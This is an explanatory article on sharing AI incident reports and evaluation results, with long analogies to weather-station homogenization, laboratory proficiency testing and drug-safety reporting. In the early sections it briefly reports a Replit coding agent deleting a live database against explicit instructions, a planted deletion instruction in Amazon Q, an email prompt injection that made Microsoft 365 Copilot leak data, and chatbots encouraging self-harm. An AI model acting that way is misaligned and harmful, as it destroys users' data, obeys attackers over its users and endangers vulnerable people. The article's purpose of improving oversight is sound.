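# Reporting and sharing AI incidents and evaluation results across developers and institutions

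## What incident reports and evaluation results can tell other organisations

AI incident reporting means recording failures of AI systems and passing the records to people who can act on them, such as other developers, customers, researchers and regulators. Organisations can share evaluation results with the same people. Both practices help because no single organisation sees all of how an AI system behaves. The company that trains a model has its own tests and logs, the businesses that build products on the model hear from their customers, and outside laboratories test it under their own conditions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signs of a single failure may be scattered among all of these organisations.

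### Five kinds of record

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke limits that its operator had set. In July 2025, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs by itself) on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case and catalogues 487 publicly disclosed agent failures and weaknesses. Public databases differ in how they define "incident", and most statutes define it more narrowly.

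A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. In July 2025, for example, a hacker planted an instruction in Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version, but according to its security bulletin, a syntax error kept the planted code from running.

A flaw is a condition of a system that would let it violate a safety or security policy, whether or not it ever has. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in roughly this sense. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private data without the user clicking on the malicious content. Kumar and colleagues record this as a demonstrated weakness because nobody documented harm to a customer.

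Counting flaws together with incidents distorts the statistics. In that catalogue, 285 records describe weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, and 5 of those involve real harm. Another 202 describe attacks in the wild or failures that no attacker provoked, and 179 of those involve real harm. Overall, 38% of the records involve real harm, but that share would fall if researchers simply published more weaknesses.

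An evaluation result records what a system can do or tends to do, and the conditions under which it was tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and seize, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network had no active defenders, and the testers gave the model access to it at the start.

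An audit checks a system, an organisation or a body of published claims against a stated standard. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) audited published test scores by rerunning three models on fourteen tests from HELM, a public test collection, and comparing the scores answer by answer. On one test, the official run and the rerun had drawn different examples from the same data, so their answers could not be compared. On another, a model had zeros in the official record because its answers were blank. In the rerun it produced answers, but most were wrong.

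### What sharing is for

The most immediate use of shared reports is to warn other organisations, and one well-described case is enough to do that. A flaw in one model often exists in competitors' models too. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting channels and found that the organisations receiving reports do not pass them on by default, so anyone who finds a flaw common to many systems has to report it to each affected company separately. The forms also vary in length, from 7 fields to 53.

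Finding causes shared by several organisations requires more cases, described in enough detail to compare. Agent failures arise from the model together with its passwords, its tools and the untrusted text it reads, so a company that has had two failures cannot easily tell which part is specific to its own setup. A pooled record can also expose a gap in testing that organisations share. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a widely available suite of 1,054 test cases for agents. Every case in the suite starts with an attacker, but 92 of the catalogued failures involved none, so a developer relying only on InjecAgent would have had no test for what happened at Replit.

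The remaining two uses are statistical and require data of a much higher standard. One is estimating how often something goes wrong, and the other is finding out whether two evaluators are measuring the same thing.

### Why a count of reports is not a count of events

An event reaches a shared record only if somebody notices it and somebody then reports it. So, leaving aside duplicates and false reports:

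reports = events × chance of detection × chance that a detected event is reported

Suppose 1,000 events occur in one year among the members of a reporting scheme. The members detect 40% of them and report 10% of those they detect. The next year there are 800 events. Members detect 50% of them because monitoring has improved, and report 25% of those they detect because they have come to trust the scheme.

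| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000 | 800 | −20% |
| Detected | 400 | 400 | none |
| Reported | 40 | 100 | +150% |

The situation had improved, and the members knew of exactly as many events as before, but anyone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that it had become two and a half times worse. Reports can also fall while events increase, if a scheme makes its members afraid to report.

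Epidemiologists face the same problem with infectious disease. Some sick people never see a doctor, and others see one but are missing from the official statistics. Epidemiologists distinguish between these two losses because the remedies differ. *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* (Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of how to estimate the number of people with symptoms from the number of reports. If 60% of people with symptoms seek care, and the health service reports 55% of those, then 1,000 reports imply 1,000 ÷ (0.60 × 0.55), or about 3,000 people with symptoms.

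The percentages have to come from a source other than the reports. British researchers obtained theirs for stomach infections by asking a sample of the public every week about diarrhoea and vomiting, and requesting a stool sample from anyone who had been ill. The equivalent for AI would be to search a random sample of deployments for failures, whether or not anyone had complained. A correction factor from one setting would probably not apply to another, because Gibbons and colleagues found that the factors varied between countries even for the same disease.

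There is only fragmentary evidence of this kind for AI. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services, by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people rather than automated monitors had reported 38.3% of the incidents. This is a rough estimate of the share of known incidents that the monitors missed, and it doesn't include incidents that both people and monitors missed.

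Some kinds of incident are more likely to be recorded than others. Databases built from news coverage over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies, a bias that *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) acknowledges in its own data. The record is therefore unrepresentative as well as incomplete. The bias also changes over time, because public interest in AI brings more reports while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes both effects and suggests that the second is now probably much larger.

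Duplicates can inflate incident counts. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched a news-based monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, for American cases linking chatbots to self-harm. They found 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed repeats and general articles.

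### Denominators

Even a perfect count of events can't show whether a system has become more dangerous, because use may have grown as well. That requires a rate, which is the number of events divided by the amount of use or exposure. In the example above, events fell by 20%, but if use doubled from 1 million tasks to 2 million, the rate fell by 60%, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500.

Mengesha and colleagues attempted such a calculation for chatbots and self-harm in the United States. Their denominator was the number of conversations in which a user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and their numerator was how many of those had a chatbot that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. No source publishes either figure. To estimate the denominator, they took OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal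 planning or intent, and scaled it up using estimates of American chatbot use. For the numerator, they used OpenAI's figures on how often successive models had responded badly.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations at risk | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per conversation at risk | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds, while the risk per conversation fell by nearly half. The total is useful for planning crisis services, and the risk per conversation for judging whether the newer models are safer.

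These numbers are uncertain, though. OpenAI had measured bad responses on "challenging" conversations, so applying the percentages to all conversations probably overstates the harm in both years. The calculation also assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. After allowing for rough errors in their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 58.6% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen, which makes that conclusion plausible but well short of established.

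Even large differences in incident data are hard to interpret without usage figures. Among the cases in Kumar and colleagues' catalogue where a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those with assistants. Autonomy may not explain this difference. Nobody knows how much each type of system was used, and far more of the records on autonomous systems come from failures in the field, which usually become public because they caused harm.

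### The conditions behind a score

An evaluation has one clear advantage over an incident count because the tester chose the tasks and knows how many there were. However, the score depends on the whole test setup, not just the model.

Evaluation results can depend on which version of a model was tested. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview on the same simulated network, the newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With only ten attempts, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 11% and 60%, so chance could explain the difference. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the newer version's 3 successes in 10 attempts on a second network, which the earlier version had never completed. Both versions had the same name, and Epoch AI, a research group, thinks this helps explain why some people saw no notable advantage for Mythos Preview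 over a rival model.

Scores also depend on the prompts and settings, meaning what the tester tells the model and how much it may write. AISI allowed 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit, so a tester who sets a higher limit should expect a higher score. The software that puts the questions and marks the answers, called a harness, can matter even more. Batzner and colleagues note that an older model, LLaMA 65B, scored 63.7 under one harness and 48.8 under another on nominally the same exam.

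An agent's results also depend on the tools it uses. On one benchmark in Batzner and colleagues' data, replacing one agent program with another raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another, so no fixed correction can convert scores between the two programs. For this reason, Epoch AI lists results on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, by combination of model and agent program.

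Evaluation results also depend on the computing resources available during the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running one model on the same Terminal-Bench tasks under six different resource limits. The model scored 6 percentage points higher under the loosest limits than under the strictest, a larger gap than many between neighbours on a leaderboard. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes. The rest came from approaches that work only with plenty of memory, so the looser limits made the test easier. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later used Anthropic's method to recalibrate their tasks.

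The number of attempts affects a score in two ways. First, a score from a single attempt per task is noisy. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* and found that such a score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Second, the effect of extra attempts depends on how success is counted. In September 2026 the testing company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 20 of 22 short security challenges "at least once". If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.3 and n = 10 that is 97%, so one table could correctly list the model at 30% and another at 97%.

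Finally, results depend on the scorer, which may be a person, a program or another AI model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for chemical and biological tests, includes a reporting template in which testers name any model that did the grading, give its instructions and explain how disagreements between graders were settled. The way a score is calculated can also mislead. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and Batzner and colleagues show that identical predictions from one model can score 5.47 or 8.79, depending on whether the program averages over tokens or words.

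Testers seldom publish these details. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the measurement. Where developers and outside testers had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries gave none of those settings, and the outside testers' entries gave 16.6% of them on average.

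Cross-checking is rare, since only one organisation had reported scores for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Reuel and colleagues found 181 sets of scores in which different organisations had reported on the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than a 5% threshold. Some of these differences are due to ordinary sampling error, which the threshold does not account for. Readers cannot work out how much without knowing the evaluation conditions, which are missing from the reports, so they learn far less from the disagreements than they could.

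### What holds organisations back

Organisations face four recurring obstacles to sharing incident reports and evaluation results. A report may become evidence in a lawsuit or the basis for a fine, and Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, warn that the prospect of fines can cause a voluntary scheme to fail. A company that reports candidly may look less safe than a competitor that doesn't. The details others need to understand a failure or a score, such as prompts, tools and system design, may be trade secrets. Finally, an exact account of an unfixed flaw, or a full transcript from a test of dangerous abilities, can help attackers as well as defenders.

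## From the 1890s: how weather observers and laboratories check one another's measurements

When two laboratories publish different scores for one AI model, readers often cannot tell whether the model or the measurement changed. Weather services and medical laboratories faced the same problem much earlier. Weather services learned to compare records from nearby stations, and medical laboratories began to measure identical samples and compare their results.

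### Neighbouring weather stations

Congress set up the US Weather Bureau in 1890 and made a network of volunteer observers one of its main duties. According to the National Weather Service, the Bureau's successor, the network had grown to nearly 2,000 by 1891. It is now called the Cooperative Observer Program. The Service's *What is the Coop Program?* gives its size as more than 8,700 volunteers, though an undated factsheet from the Service gives more than 7,000.

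A weather station rarely stays the same for a century. The observer moves house and takes the thermometer along, an electronic thermometer replaces a glass one, or a car park replaces a field. Often nobody recorded what changed or when. *Benchmarking the performance of pairwise homogenization of surface temperatures* (Williams, Menne and Thorne, 2012) describes the resulting biases as comparable in size to the signal of climate change.

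Neighbouring stations can reveal it, because they share the same weather. If a climatologist subtracts one station's monthly temperatures from another's, most of the weather cancels out and a fairly steady difference remains. A lasting jump in that difference means that something happened at one of the two stations, and a third station shows which. Here is an invented example, in degrees Celsius:

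| Difference | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station A − station B | 1.0 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| Station A − station C | −0.5 | 0.3 | +0.8 |
| Station B − station C | −1.5 | −1.5 | none |

B and C still agree with each other as they did before, so the change was at A. Subtracting 0.8 from A's later readings makes its record continuous again.

*Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons* (Menne and Williams, 2009) describes a program that automates this reasoning for thousands of stations. The program pairs each station with about 40 well-matched neighbours and searches for jumps in the difference between each pair's temperatures. For each date, it counts how many of a station's pairs show a jump. It attributes the jump to the station with the highest count, removes that station's jumps from its neighbours' counts and repeats the process. It estimates the size of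 a jump by taking the median of estimates from at least three neighbours whose own records are steady for two years on either side. For Chula Vista in California, the program found two significant jumps in the maximum temperatures, which matched documented moves of the station in January 1982 and April 1985.

An older and simpler method compares each station with an average of its neighbours, but that average includes every neighbour's faults. Menne and Williams simulated a steady station with five neighbours whose records each contained two jumps. Their program correctly left the steady station's record alone in 95% of trials, while the averaging method never did.

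In simulated records a century long, the program detected 67% of the artificial jumps, and about 7% of the jumps it reported were false. The jumps it missed were mostly small. Even so, the corrections removed more than four fifths of the typical error in a record's long-term trend. False alarms rose to about 20% when the simulated stations also drifted gradually, because the start or end of a drift looks much like a jump.

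Gradual drift also caused problems in real data. The station at Cheesman, Colorado, repeatedly drifted away from its neighbours, sometimes by more than 4 °C in five years, and then jumped back. The program removed the jumps but kept the drifts, which left Cheesman with a physically absurd trend. Menne and Williams therefore made it treat every break as a simple jump, which brings a station back into agreement with its neighbours. However, the program may then remove the effect of a real local change, such as a town growing up around the thermometer, along with the errors.

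The method also depends on stations changing at different times. About two thirds of the American stations switched to electronic thermometers in the mid and late 1980s, and the comparison could detect this because the switch was staggered. If every station had switched on the same day, comparing them would not have revealed the change. Chan et al. (2024) note that pairwise comparison is still the most common way to correct land temperature records, and that existing estimates of average continental temperature for 1880 to 1940 differ by up to 0.2 °C.

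### From a survey in Pennsylvania to a legal duty

Unlike weather stations, laboratories can all measure samples of the same blood. In 1946 the pathologists W. P. Belk and F. William Sunderman had hospital laboratories across Pennsylvania analyse identical samples for common substances. They published the results in 1947, and unsatisfactory answers outnumbered satisfactory ones. The physicians who relied on these laboratories had no way of knowing this, since each patient's blood normally went to only one laboratory.

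The survey became the model for a national one. The College of American Pathologists' *First CAP Chemistry Survey* recounts that the college's standards committee proposed a trial with 100 to 200 laboratories in November 1947. By 1949 the scheme was posting samples to 650 participants, about 500 of whom sent back answers. This began routine proficiency testing, in which an organiser tests many laboratories by sending them all the same sample.

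Participation was voluntary until the Clinical Laboratories Improvement Act of 1967, which covered only the minority of laboratories that handled specimens across state lines. In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards estimated that the United States had 15,000 or more clinical laboratories, some of them under little or no control. After newspapers reported in 1987 that careless laboratories had missed cervical cancers, Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing* describes the law's aim as uniform quality at all sites that test patients' specimens.

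eCFR's *Proficiency Testing Programs by Specialty and Subspecialty*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations, currently requires a bacteriology programme to hold at least three test events a year with at least five samples in each. The pass mark for most tests is 80%, or four samples out of five. For blood groups, where a mistake can kill, it is 100%. eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty* gives a score of zero to a laboratory that skips an event without a valid excuse or returns its answers late, so a laboratory cannot protect its record by withholding results. A laboratory that fails must correct the cause and keep the documentation for two years.

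Failing two events in a row, or two out of three, counts as "unsuccessful" performance and exposes the laboratory to sanctions from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal regulator. eCFR's *Laboratory Requirements* gives the heaviest, called principal sanctions, as suspending, limiting or revoking the laboratory's certificate and ending its Medicare payments. The first time a laboratory's performance is unsuccessful, CMS may order training or technical help instead. FindLaw's *Condition* lists three exceptions: immediate danger to patients, no satisfactory evidence that the laboratory has fixed the problem, and a poor record.

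The rule of two failures protects good laboratories from bad luck, but it also gives poor ones a fair chance of avoiding sanctions. Suppose a laboratory gets each sample right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will fail about one event in twelve, but it has only a 2% chance of failing at least two of three events. For a laboratory that gets each sample right only 70% of the time, that chance is 46%, so more than half of such laboratories would get through a year without sanctions.

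### One round, step by step

Proficiency testing has spread beyond medicine to fields such as concrete, food and beehive pests. One international standard, ISO/IEC 17043, sets requirements for the organisers, and another, ISO 13528, covers the statistics.

The organiser first prepares samples. *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* describes a programme that mostly uses plasma and urine from patients with confirmed diagnoses. Several reference laboratories try out each sample before the mailing. When real specimens are scarce, organisers add a known amount of the substance to a clean sample. A urine sample for a morphine test, for instance, must also contain the compound that the body converts morphine into, to resemble the urine of someone who took the drug.

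The organiser next checks the samples for homogeneity, because differences between laboratories' results could otherwise come from the samples. Under ISO 13528, the organiser typically picks at least ten of the packaged samples at random and measures each one twice. The differences between paired measurements show how much the method itself varies, which lets the organiser estimate how much the samples differ. The standard deviation between samples should be no more than 0.3 times the standard deviation used for scoring. If the scoring standard deviation is 4 units, the standard deviation between samples can be up to 1.2 units, which widens the spread of results by only about 4%.

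In a 2023 American test for firearms examiners, the company Collaborative Testing Services sent out sets of fired bullets and asked which had come from a particular gun. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) recounts that one laboratory bought two sets. The same guns had fired the bullets in both, but only one set had marks clear enough for a definite answer, so an examiner's score depended partly on which set they received.

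After the check, the organiser sends out the samples with instructions and a deadline. *Reliability of Morphological and PCR Methods for the Official Diagnosis* describes a European test on recognising the small hive beetle. Each laboratory received a random code number to keep its results confidential and had 24 days to reply.

The organiser must also set the assigned value, the value taken as correct. It can come from the amount the organiser put in, a certified reference material, a few expert laboratories or the participants. If it comes from the participants, a single bad result can distort it. If seven laboratories report 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102 and 160, the mean is 108 and the standard deviation is 23. The six laboratories that agree all fall below the mean, and the one that is badly wrong is only 2.3 standard deviations above it.

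Robust statistics are calculations that a few extreme results can barely affect. The simplest is the median, here 100. To measure the spread, the organiser takes each result's distance from the median, finds the median of those distances (2) and multiplies it by 1.483 to make it comparable to an ordinary standard deviation. This gives about 3, so the laboratory that reported 160 is now 20 standard deviations from the median. The US regulations permit a cruder method, in which the organiser discards results more than three standard deviations from the original mean and averages the rest. That method would not remove the 160, because no result in a group of seven can lie more than about 2.3 standard deviations from the group's mean. It works better with the larger groups that programmes usually have.

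With an assigned value and a standard deviation, the organiser can work out each laboratory's z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) ÷ standard deviation set for the test

Take an assigned value of 100 and a standard deviation of 4:

| Result | Calculation | z-score | Class under ISO 13528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | 3 ÷ 4 | 0.75 | acceptable (2 or less, in either direction) |
| 91 | −9 ÷ 4 | −2.25 | warning signal (between 2 and 3) |
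| 113 | 13 ÷ 4 | 3.25 | action signal (3 or more) |

The standard deviation in this formula should preferably reflect how accurate the results need to be for their purpose. If organisers instead used the spread of each round's results, a group of imprecise laboratories would be judged too leniently. If competent laboratories' results vary by the chosen standard deviation, about one in twenty will get a warning or worse by chance, and about one in 370 will get an action signal. A single warning is therefore weak evidence of a problem, but ISO 13528 treats an action signal, or warnings in two successive rounds, as grounds for an investigation.

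The assigned value is uncertain when it comes from a small group. With ten participants and a spread of 4, its standard uncertainty is about 1.6. Under ISO 13528, the organiser allows for this by enlarging the divisor, here from 4 to 4.3, so the laboratory that reported 91 scores −2.09 instead of −2.25.

Testing improves a laboratory's work only when someone follows up on poor results. *Laboratory evaluation and assistance efforts* (Boone, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes how the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) sent staff, around 1980, to laboratories that had done badly in its postal tests. The staff reviewed each laboratory's procedures, used carefully characterised samples to trace the errors and helped to correct them. In a study of Ethiopian hospitals, *Performances and determinants of proficiency testing in clinical laboratory services*, the odds of a failed result were seven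 times higher where the laboratory had taken no corrective action over earlier problems. The hospitals' overall failure rate fell from 40.3% in 2020 to 20.6% in 2022, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much of that improvement the testing caused.

Westgard, a firm that trains laboratory staff in quality control, notes that little strong scientific literature examines whether proficiency testing improves laboratories, and that the case for it rests largely on experience and anecdote. There is much stronger evidence that the tests reveal errors.

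### Announced tests and blind tests

A laboratory that recognises a test sample can give it to its best technician or measure it several times. Its score then reflects its best work, which may be a poor guide to how well it measures an ordinary patient's specimen. In a blind test, the laboratory cannot tell the test sample from its routine work.

The best-known comparison of the two comes from the CDC. Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985), in *Crisis in drug testing*, studied 13 laboratories that analysed urine for 262 methadone clinics. The clinics submitted prepared samples as if they had come from patients. The table gives the range from the best laboratory to the worst:

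| Drug | Missed when present | Reported when absent |
|---|---|---|
| Barbiturates | 11–94% | 0–6% |
| Amphetamines | 19–100% | 0–37% |
| Methadone | 0–33% | 0–66% |
| Cocaine | 0–100% | 0–6% |
| Codeine | 0–100% | 0–7% |
| Morphine | 5–100% | 0–10% |

For four of the six drugs, at least one laboratory missed every sample that contained the drug. Hansen and colleagues concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests.

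Hawks and Chiang (1986) describe the study's limits in *Urine Testing for Drugs of Abuse*. The data dated from 1973 to 1981, the blind tests covered a small number of selected laboratories, and most of those laboratories used technology that was out of date by 1986. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about drug testing in later years. The gap between announced and blind results is harder to dismiss, because the CDC had sent these laboratories the same samples both ways, and old equipment would have affected both sets of results equally.

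The US military was already running blind tests on a large scale. Hawks and Chiang describe a programme that sent 24 drug-free and 12 drug-containing samples a week to field units. The units passed these on to the laboratories among their own specimens, under social security numbers that the organisers supplied. Laboratories had to identify 90% of the positive samples correctly. After a single false positive, a laboratory had to stop reporting any results and retest every positive from the two weeks before and after. The laboratories had reported no false positives on control samples for three years.

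That is a good record, but it doesn't rule out false positives in routine testing. If the 24 drug-free samples a week were the total for all the laboratories, they add up to about 3,700 in three years. With no errors in 3,700 samples, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.08%. The laboratories handled more than 200,000 specimens a month, so that rate could mean about 160 false positives a month.

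Blind tests are laborious because the sample has to look real in every respect. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that ordinary forensic proficiency tests differ from casework in their packaging, paperwork and distribution, so analysts know at once that they are being tested. Before the Houston Forensic Science Center introduced blind tests in six sections, it studied how each one received evidence and moved it through the laboratory (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019, *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*). The centre runs blind tests in addition to the announced tests that its accreditation requires.

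Blinding also matters when one expert checks another's conclusion. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner did not know what the first had decided. This suggests that many of the ordinary, non-blind checks were not independent. The study cannot show that the blind checks were more accurate, because nobody knew the right answers in those cases.

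For the same reason, American laboratories may not send proficiency samples to another laboratory or discuss their answers before the deadline. A weak laboratory that copied a strong one's answers would pass, but its patients would still get its own, less reliable results. Copying would also distort any assigned value calculated from participants' results, because one laboratory's result would be counted more than once. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, warns that penalties may include loss of the laboratory's certificate for at least a year and two-year bans for its director and owner.

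The ban conflicts slightly with another federal rule, which requires laboratories to treat test samples the same way as patients' specimens. A laboratory that always sends unusual patient specimens elsewhere for confirmation must not do so with a test sample. The regulators accepted a less realistic test to keep the answers independent.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

A consensus can only show how far a laboratory is from the others. Suppose the true value is 100, but most laboratories used the same faulty calibration fluid and report about 110. With a standard deviation of 4, the laboratory that correctly reports 100 scores −2.5 and gets a warning. The weather network has the same problem, because a fault common to every station doesn't show up in the differences between them.

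In the firearms test of 2023, the consensus differed from the truth. None of the four bullets had come from the suspect gun. One was obviously a different type, and nearly all of the roughly 280 examiners ruled it out. On the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches, 32% were correct and 48% were "inconclusive". The company also scored "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer. Of the definite answers on these three bullets, 37% were wrong. Scurich and Albright report that error rates on this company's firearms tests are generally 1% or less, and that its president had acknowledged commercial pressure to make its tests easier. Low error rates on easy tests would not help a court judge the risk of error in a difficult case.

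For some substances, medical laboratories can avoid the problem of consensus by using a reference method, a slower and more exact procedure whose accuracy specialists have established independently. If the assigned value comes from a reference method, a mistake shared by many participants does not affect it. Firearms examiners mostly lack an equivalent solution.

Comparing a laboratory's result with a reference value can still be misleading if the test sample behaves differently from a patient's blood. Organisers often freeze-dry serum or add substances to it so that it survives transport and covers a useful range of concentrations. These changes can affect the readings of some instruments, which laboratories call a matrix effect. An instrument that is accurate for patients might then read 10% high on the test sample, and organisers who compared that reading with the reference value would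 wrongly attribute the error to the laboratory.

Programmes commonly avoid this by comparing each laboratory only with its peer group, the laboratories that use similar instruments and methods. That is fair to the laboratories, but it brings back the problem of consensus. If one manufacturer's instrument reads too high for real patients as well, the laboratories that use it will agree with one another and all pass.

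Organisers can fairly compare all the results with one reference value if the sample is commutable, meaning that different methods respond to it just as they do to patients' specimens. The College of American Pathologists' *2003 fresh frozen human serum sample* (2003) describes an attempt to supply such a sample, using fresh frozen serum designed to be free of matrix effects. The college graded each laboratory twice, once against its peers and once against the reference methods. A laboratory that passed the first comparison but failed the second kept its pass for accreditation, and regulators never saw the second grade. Laboratories could learn about an error without a penalty, but neither they nor their instruments' manufacturers had to correct it. CLN, a magazine for laboratory professionals, suggests that such accuracy-based surveys may be a new paradigm in laboratory medicine.

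### Comparing the national standards

A reference method depends on a standard, and national standards can disagree. Each country's metrology institute maintains its own realisation of units such as the kilogram and the volt, and calibrates other instruments against it. On 14 October 1999, the directors of the institutes of 38 countries and representatives of two international organisations signed a mutual recognition arrangement in Paris. It was meant to let a calibration certificate from one country be accepted in the others, based on published comparisons instead of trust alone.

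The institutes test one another through key comparisons. A group of them measures the same object or material, often sending it from one institute to the next, and each reports a value and an uncertainty. The organisers then calculate a reference value, for example by giving more weight to results with smaller uncertainties. For each institute they publish a "degree of equivalence", which consists of the difference between its result and the reference value, and the uncertainty of that difference at a 95% level of confidence.

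A z-score measures every laboratory's result against the same standard deviation, whereas a key comparison takes into account the uncertainty each institute claims for its own result. Suppose two institutes both report a value 3 units above the reference value, and the uncertainty of that difference is 5 units for one and 1 unit for the other. The first institute's result is consistent with the reference value, but the second has probably claimed more precision than it can deliver. An institute that exaggerates its precision therefore risks having its result found inconsistent with the reference value.

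Not every institute can take part in every global comparison, so regional organisations run their own and include a few institutes that also took part in the global one. If one of these institutes was 2 units above the global reference value, and a second institute in the region measures 1 unit more than it does, the second institute is about 3 units above the global reference value. The uncertainty of that result is larger, because linking the two comparisons adds some uncertainty.

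The reference value in a key comparison is still usually a consensus among the participants, although, according to the text of the arrangement, an individual institute's result may be closer to the true value of the unit. Other institutes review each institute's claims about what it can measure, and how precisely, before those claims enter a public database. If an institute's result in a key comparison doesn't support its claim, it has to find and correct the fault, state a larger uncertainty or withdraw the claim.

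## From the 1960s: pooling reports of harm from medicines and hospitals

Since the 1960s, drug safety programmes have asked doctors to report suspected side effects and have looked for patterns in the pooled reports. They cannot work like a laboratory survey, in which every participant measures a sample of the same material, because a side effect happens to one patient, whose doctor may or may not suspect the drug, and no organiser knows the right answer in advance.

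### Thalidomide and the early warning schemes

Drug companies faced few obstacles to marketing a new medicine in the 1950s, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*. Thalidomide was sold as a remedy for nausea in pregnancy, and women who took it gave birth to thousands of babies with deformed or missing limbs. In 1961 an Australian doctor, William McBride, suggested the connection in a letter to *The Lancet*. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that McBride had seen malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug, compared with a usual rate of 1.5%. Widukind Lenz made the same connection in Germany at about the same time.

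A single doctor could notice an effect that large, but most side effects are much rarer. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in 1 of every 10,000 users, and each doctor prescribes it to 100 people. Only about one doctor in a hundred will see a case, and hardly any will see two. A thousand such doctors will see about ten cases, but nobody will notice the pattern unless the doctors send their reports to the same place.

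The British government formed a committee on drug safety under Sir Derrick Dunlop. Dunlop invited Bill Inman, a physician who had worked for the drug company ICI, to develop an early warning procedure (Killgore, 2015, *Seeing yellow*). The procedure began in 1964 as the Yellow Card scheme. Health professionals report voluntarily and need only suspect that a medicine caused harm. Patients, parents and carers can now report too (MHRA, the UK regulator, *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*). The British law that let officials refuse approval to a new drug took effect only in 1971.

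A drug reaction may be so rare that even a whole country has too few cases for anyone to notice it. In 1963 the World Health Assembly called for the systematic collection of information on serious drug reactions, and in 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) started an international programme with ten member countries. WHO's *Networks* says the programme now has more than 170 member countries and territories. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden has run the programme since 1978, and its database held over 17 million reports by May 2018, according to Medsafe (2018), New Zealand's medicines regulator.

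### Finding a signal without a denominator

The pooled reports don't show how many people took each drug, so nobody can calculate from them how often a drug causes a reaction. Analysts can still compare drugs with one another. They work out what share of one drug's reports concern a particular reaction, and divide it by the same share for all other drugs. The result is the proportional reporting ratio, which the UK regulator uses with Yellow Card data, as *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset* notes. Here is an invented example:

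| | This reaction | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 380 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 19,900 | 20,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = [a/(a+b)] ÷ [c/(c+d)] = (20/400) ÷ (100/20,000) = 5% ÷ 0.5% = 10

Small numbers can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts add other conditions. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* requires at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. In this example, the drug would then have about 2.4 reports of the reaction instead of 20. The chi-squared value is about 136 and the interval runs from about 6 to 16, so the example meets all four conditions.

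The ratio can stay the same even when many reactions go unreported. If doctors reported every reaction to every drug half as often, all four counts would halve and the ratio would still be 10. The method needs only reports that name a product and a type of harm, so in principle it would also work on a pool of AI incident reports.

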